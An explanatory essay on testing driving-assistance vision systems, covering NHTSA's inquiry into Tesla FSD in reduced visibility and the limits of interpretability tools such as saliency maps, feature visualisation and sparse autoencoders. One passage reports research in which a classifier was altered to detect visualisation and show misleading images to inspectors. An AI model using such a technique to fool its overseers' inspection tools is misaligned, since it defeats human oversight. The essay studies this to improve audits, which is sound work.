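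NHTSA's investigation mostly leaves out ordinary rain and darkness, which the AAA and IIHS tests cover. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car can't clear, and wipers and headlights can deal with ordinary rain and darkness.

Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including the one for details of each crash. The detection distances, the mileage and the counts of correct warnings were still due on 12 August. At the date of the memo the investigation was open, there had been no recall, and NHTSA had not made a final decision on whether a defect exists. Tesla may ask NHTSA to keep parts of its answers confidential, so the distances may never become public in full.

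### Why nine crashes do not give a failure rate

Crash records can show that a failure occurs in real use, which tests on altered images cannot do. They can also reveal combinations of conditions that no tester had listed. But calculating a failure rate also requires the exposure, meaning how far the system drove in the relevant conditions.

If FSD drove 20 million miles in fog, dust and strong glare over the period, nine crashes would be a rate of 0.45 per million miles. If it drove 300 million, the rate would be 0.03. Both rates would triple if Tesla's records missed two out of three crashes. Dividing nine by the 3.2 million vehicles would be no better, because that figure includes cars whose owners seldom use FSD or live where fog is rare.

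NHTSA requested separate mileage for FSD and manual driving, but not for foggy and clear conditions. A fair comparison with human drivers would need both breakdowns, since people may switch FSD off when fog thickens, or switch it on because they are struggling to see.

NHTSA counts a crash as relevant if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it began. Without that rule, a crash would not count if the system handed control back one second before impact, even though the driver could have done very little in that second.

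Even a well-documented crash leaves some doubt about its cause, because investigators can't replay it in clear air the way a renderer can redraw a scene without fog. Camera footage and vehicle logs can show that FSD never detected the vehicle ahead while glare covered the picture. This is good reason to suspect the glare, especially if the pattern recurs in several crashes.

### From a failure map to a limit on use

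A manufacturer could use a map of where a system fails to set the limits of its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. The manufacturer would choose a requirement, measure where the system stops meeting it, set the limit some margin short of that point, and either tell the driver not to use the system beyond the limit or program the car to prevent it.

The distances in NHTSA's request 8 show how this could work. Suppose a system can classify a stopped car at no more than 60 metres in a certain fog. A car travelling at 100 km/h with a one-second reaction time needs about 81 metres to stop on dry asphalt, according to the stopping-distance formula that Vassilev and colleagues used for the stop sign. To stop within 60 metres, it has to drive at 83 km/h or less. With their figure for wet asphalt, the limit falls to about 53 km/h. Neither limit includes a margin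 for cases in which the system sees less far than usual.

A limit like this works only if the car can detect when it has reached it. A rule against using FSD when visibility is below 100 metres is of little use if neither the car nor the driver can measure visibility, and Taylor and colleagues could not reliably recognise fog from a camera alone. FSD's degradation detection system is supposed to do this. If it fails in the way NHTSA alleges, the car can enter conditions it cannot handle without anyone noticing. The driver also needs time to take over after a warning, and at 100 km/h the car covers 28 metres each second until then.

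The limit would also need new tests after major software changes, since a limit measured on one detector can be badly wrong for another. NHTSA asked Tesla to describe, for each version of FSD from 2020 to 2026, how it detects and responds to objects and what it can and can't do in poor visibility.

Tesla's public statements include no such limit. NHTSA quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, who wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about its difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla also posted that FSD could drive in whiteout conditions. In the letter, NHTSA asks Tesla whether each statement matches what the system has demonstrated in testing or on the road, and whether it implies more capability than the system has.

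## Evidence from inside the model compared with evidence from behaviour

AAA's testers could see that the Toyota braked too late in the rain, but they couldn't tell whether its software had detected the dummy and then lost track of it. An engineer with access to a model's weights and internal activity can investigate such questions. The table lists the main tools for vision models. A unit is one of the small computing elements that make up a network's layers.

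| Method | What it produces | What it should reveal about a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | A heat map over one image | Which part of the picture led to the wrong output |
| Feature visualisation | An artificial image for one unit | What the unit responds to, such as wheels or snow |
| Sparse autoencoder | A short list of features active in an image | Which concepts were present or missing when the model failed |

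### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency map is the gradient, ∂S/∂x, where x is the image and S is the model's score for a class. It measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Among other methods, Guided Backprop discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network, and GradCAM stops at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map. If a detector mistakes a train for a bus and the map highlights the road beside it, an engineer would suspect that the road caused the mistake.

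In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, redrawing the map after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map of what the network learned should change completely. Gradient and GradCAM maps did change. Maps from Guided Backprop, and from a combination of it with GradCAM, stayed almost the same even when every layer was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without using a trained model.

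Some other methods multiply the gradient by the image, and their maps can mislead viewers. Suppose three pixels have values of 0, 0 and 0.9. If the gradients are 5, −2 and 1, the map is 0, 0 and 0.9. A model with random weights might give gradients of −3, 4 and −2, and a map of 0, 0 and −1.8. Both maps highlight only the third pixel because the other two are black. The sign has flipped, but a viewer who looks only at the shape will see the same object.

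*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the randomisation test's result depends on the images. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backprop marked the right object and passed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) nevertheless extended the test to detectors. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a classifier that produces its own maps, and reports that they changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still mislead.

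A map may also help people while revealing little about the model. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) showed 62 people angry and happy faces with only the pixels that a saliency method ranked highest. With 6–15% of the pixels visible, people were almost twice as certain with Guided Backprop as with the plain gradient, measured by how seldom they chose "I don't know". Yet Guided Backprop had failed the 2018 test. Outlines probably help a person to read a face whether or not the model used them. How well the model itself classified the masked faces did not predict which maps people found useful.

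### Cues that nobody suspected

A spurious cue is something that accompanies an object in the training images without being part of it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations would expose such cues. The researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a model as dependent on a cue if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class.

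On X-rays with the tag, the maps marked it. Their average similarity to an ideal map of the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, where 1 means identical. But maps from normal models that ignored the tag scored 0.46 to 0.61, so an engineer could easily wrongly suspect a normal model of relying on it. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

Bad weather poses the same difficulty as blur, because a saliency map shows where in a picture the evidence lies, and fog and darkness affect the whole picture. A map might show that a detector ignored a car in fog, but we would already know that from the missing bounding box.

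Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a classifier of dog breeds. When people saw only predictions and had no warning about possible cues, the median rating was 4 for both sound and faulty models. When they were also shown any of three kinds of explanation, still without a warning, the rating for the faulty model fell to 3. People were warier, but not enough to reject the model, and with one of the methods they gave the sound model a 3 as well. The faulty model's rating fell to 2 only when people were warned about possible cues and shown explanations from TCAV, a method that measures how far a class score depends on a concept the user has named.

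*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, using a different measure to argue that some explanations may detect unknown cues. If that is right, those explanations contain information about the cues, but an engineer might still be unable to find it without knowing what to look for.

### Feature visualisation

A saliency map concerns one image, whereas feature visualisation is meant to show what a unit responds to in general. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the unit more active. If the result looks like feathers, the researcher concludes that the unit detects feathers.

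Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's visualisation can have nothing to do with how the unit responds to photographs. They added a small circuit to a classifier that detected whether the input was a photograph or a visualisation in progress, and passed on different signals in the two cases. The last layer's visualisations then showed whatever the researchers chose, including the *Mona Lisa*, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly identical visualisations, with no change in accuracy.

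Few developers are likely to build such a circuit, so the researchers also examined a normal network, Inception-V1. They took visualisations of its output units, such as the one for cats, and fed them back into the network. If the cat visualisation shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the layers, its activations were no more similar to those from cat photographs than activations from photographs of other classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

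Geirhos and colleagues showed mathematically why better visualisations would not solve the problem. A visualisation shows the input that makes a unit most active, but you can infer little about a function's other values from its highest point. They proved that even a user who knows both the highest and lowest points can't reliably predict the unit's response to a new image. One exception is a unit whose response is known to change slowly enough from one input to the next. This condition resembles the smoothness assumption behind ALONSO's maps.

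Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a theory about it. The work on bird feeders below follows this recommendation.

### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues used internal features to find failures in ImageNet classifiers, then confirmed the failures on real photographs. A classifier's last layer computes the score for a class by adding up weighted activity from the layer before. They regrouped this sum into components:

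score for class k = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + a constant

Each α is the contribution of one component, a pattern of activity, to the score for image x. The researchers selected ten components for each class and visualised each one. A person looked at the visualisations and at the training images with the highest α, and marked components that showed something other than the class. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000. After a second person's check, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

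One component of the hummingbird score responded to red bird feeders, which were visible in about 15% of the class's training images. If the component drove the prediction, a feeder with no bird should be enough to produce the label "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues sorted nine million web photographs by the component's α and also searched for pictures of feeders. They found many pictures of feeders without hummingbirds that four classifiers all labelled "hummingbird". Some showed bees on the feeder, even though "bee" was one of the available labels. The classifiers also labelled graffiti without a train as "freight car".

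Accuracy on ImageNet's own test images would not have revealed this, because feeders in those images appear with hummingbirds, so the model answers correctly. Methods that group a model's errors would also have missed it, because there were no errors to group. Examining the internal component led to a test that no one had thought to run.

The researchers then collected 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, all without the object itself. They measured how often a classifier gives a higher probability to a true member of the class than to one of these photographs. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that can't tell them apart scores 0.5.

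| Classifier | Average over 100 features |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used to find the features | 0.630 |
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet | 0.850 |
| ViT-B, trained first on a larger collection | 0.917 |

Subtracting the spurious components' positive contributions raised the first classifier's score to 0.763 and lowered its ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points. The higher score is further evidence that the components caused the errors. The stronger models gained much less, about 0.01 for each ViT-B.

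The researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had misclassified, so none of these figures is a failure rate. The photographs show that feeders can trigger the wrong label, but not how often they do.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single units are awkward to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that networks represent more features than they have units, by giving each feature a pattern of activity across many units. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to separate these patterns. A common version takes a layer's activity h and computes

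z = TopK(W(h − b) + c), ĥ = Vz + b

The list z is several times longer than h. TopK keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, and V rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the original activity from the entries that remain. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make ĥ as close to h as possible. Because only a few entries can be active at once, researchers hope that each will stand for one recognisable thing, such as wheels.

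*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) studies false alarms in vision-language models that look for hazards on building sites. It keeps 32 features active at a time and looks for ones that indicate a worker, an excavator or the relation between them. With thousands of features, some will match any given label by chance, so the study ranks the features on one set of images and tests them on another.

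Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, used an autoencoder with 49,152 features to predict when CLIP would misclassify an image. A second network used the 300 most active features to estimate whether CLIP's answer was wrong. On ImageNet pictures, including blurred and noisy ones, it ranked a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one 81.4% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the best rival method. This is too weak for an alarm in a car, because a threshold that correctly sorts 95% of one group (either the right or the wrong answers) missorts 64.6% of the other.

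Of the 1,000 features most often active in CLIP, 703 were specific to particular classes when it answered correctly, and 616 when it failed on corrupted images. For pictures of triumphal arches, a feature for the underside of an arch was no longer active when CLIP failed. This describes the failure in more detail than a wrong label does, but it may not explain it, since a model that fails to recognise an arch will naturally have weak arch features. Many features also had no clear meaning, and people found a consistent class concept in only a quarter of the 2,458 strongest.

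A newer method also traces how features influence one another. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, used cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce the computation between layers. The trained weights show how strongly one feature feeds into another. To find spurious cues, the researchers looked for features that strongly influenced a class but seldom appeared in varied photographs of it. The method picked out bird feeders for hummingbirds and graffiti for freight cars, this time without a person inspecting each class. Both cues were already known, so they are a good check on the method but don't show how many of its new suggestions would be right.

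Chen, Li and Peng tested their account by intervening in the network. For 50 classes, they replaced the ten most influential features with their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while doing the same to random features did no harm. They then removed background features from a classifier that tended to mistake waterbirds on land for landbirds:

| Change to the classifier | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
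|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% |
| Background features removed, sparse autoencoder | 99% | 53% |
| Background features removed, transcoder | 95% | 71% |
| Random features removed | 100% | 22% |

The gain of 23 points is large, but a classifier that had only become more likely to answer "waterbird" could produce the same pattern. The published comparison leaves out landbirds on water, which would show whether this had happened. Accuracy on those images should rise if the classifier now ignores the background, and fall if it only favours waterbirds.

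### Sanity checks for sparse autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied the idea behind the 2018 saliency test to autoencoders. They first made artificial activity from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth found 43%. All four still accounted for 71% of the variation in the activity, a measure that researchers often take as a sign of success.

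They then trained autoencoders on language models while keeping each feature's direction close to a random starting point. These autoencoders did almost as well as normal ones on standard tests. They scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, on how well a written description predicted when a feature was active, and 0.73, compared with 0.72, on editing the model's answers.

The comparison is a little less damaging than it seems, because directions kept "close" to their starting points could still change considerably. They needed a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with those starting points, which allows a similarity of 0.6 with a quite different, learned direction. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variation that one design explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The results also come from artificial data and language models, so they are only indirect evidence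 about vision. They are still a good reason to distrust a feature's label until someone has tested it with an intervention or a new image.

Another problem is that autoencoders can blend features that occur together, so that one entry of z partly represents another feature. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found this in small artificial models. An autoencoder could easily blend snow on a road with the disappearance of the road's texture.

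### The case for white-box audits

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that outside examiners need more than inputs and outputs. White-box access means that they can inspect the weights and internal activity and retrain the model. The argument runs as follows:

- A model has too many possible inputs to test, so examiners fall back on inputs they think relevant and miss unusual failures.
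- They can't study parts of the system separately, for example a filter and the model behind it.
- A test reveals that something is wrong but gives little help in repairing it. Training on the failed examples may leave the underlying fault in place.
- No finite number of queries can guarantee good behaviour without further assumptions, whereas someone who understood the computation could predict the response to whole classes of input.

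Casper and colleagues also want examiners to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, which they call outside-the-box access. NHTSA sought this kind of access when it requested Tesla's internal records. To prevent leaks, examiners could work through a restricted interface or on the company's premises, under legal duties like those of financial auditors.

The bird feeders support the first point well. The last point is true but demands more than most testers need, because assuming random sampling is enough to put a useful bound on the failure rate. Understanding whole classes of input is also still mostly unrealised. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that thorough analysis has worked on simple tasks and that extending it to large models is an open problem. The methods of 2026 go further than saliency maps, but the features they list may omit most of the real ones,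 so the list can't support a claim that a model has no dangerous dependence.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with behaviour and treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. The same behavioural test works on any design, and its results accurately reflect how the system behaves in use. Internal explanations lack this accuracy, as the manipulated visualisations show. A regulator who relied on such visualisations would be trusting the company that built the network.

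### What each kind of evidence can justify

Behavioural tests show that a model fails in the conditions tested. A controlled experiment can also identify which change in the scene causes the failure, as 3DB did by varying the liquid in a mug. But it can't show which computation produced the error, and it covers only the changes that someone thought to test.

A correct account of how a model works internally could justify predictions about conditions that no one has tested. Accelerated testing requires knowing how a product fails, and such an account could provide that knowledge. But the only way to check the account is to derive a prediction from it and observe what the model does, either on a new image or after a change to its internal activity. Even if the prediction holds, the account may describe only one of several causes.

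### A detector that fails in snow

Suppose a detector finds 90% of cars on clear days but 55% in snow because it relies on the texture of the road around a car. These numbers are invented.

A tester without access to the weights could render the same streets with falling snow and snow-covered roads varied separately.

| | Bare road | Covered road |
|---|---|---|
| No falling snow | 90% | 60% |
| Falling snow | 86% | 55% |

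Snow on the ground lowers the detector's score by about 30 points, while falling flakes lower it by only 4 or 5. This rules out the flakes as the main cause, but snow on the ground changes several things at once. It hides the asphalt, brightens the picture and makes white cars harder to see. A tester could check the effect of road texture by rendering smooth grey roads without snow, but one who didn't think of texture might conclude that the detector needs more snowy training images.

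An engineer with access to the weights might start with saliency maps and find that they highlight the road beneath the cars. This suggests that the detector relies on the road, but the maps might highlight the same edges for a detector that ignored it. A sparse autoencoder might then reveal a feature that is active on asphalt and inactive in snow. The feature could represent road texture, the absence of snow, or a blend of the two, because they always occur together in the training photographs.

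The tester's grey roads can separate the two. If the feature stops activating on a smooth road without snow, it responds to texture. The engineer can then switch the feature off on clear images. If the detector finds 66% of cars instead of 90%, but still finds 89% when equally active random features are switched off, it uses the feature. Setting the feature to its usual clear-day value on images of covered roads should help the detector find some of the cars it missed. If the share found rises from 60% to 80%, the feature accounts for about two thirds of the 30-point loss.

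The engineer can now make predictions about scenes outside the original tests and compare them with those of a rival explanation, that white cars blend into the snow.

| Scene | Prediction if texture matters | Prediction if white cars blend in |
|---|---|---|
| White car on a snowy road | More misses | More misses |
| Dark car on a snowy road | More misses | Few misses |
| Dark car on a sand-covered road | More misses | Few misses |
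| White car on very smooth, dark asphalt | More misses | Few misses |

A modest number of real photographs of the other scenes would help the tester choose between the explanations, which more photographs of white cars in snow could not do. If the detector misses dark cars on sand, the explanation based on the model's internals has correctly predicted a failure that the snow tests did not cover. To learn how often such failures happen, the tester still needs a random sample of real drives.

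Combining the two kinds of evidence also helps to check a repair. Suppose the developer retrains the detector on snowy images and it now finds 85% of cars on snow-covered roads. If switching off the texture feature on clear images still lowers its detection rate by 24 points, the detector has probably learned to handle snow as a special case, and the developer should next test it on sand-covered roads.
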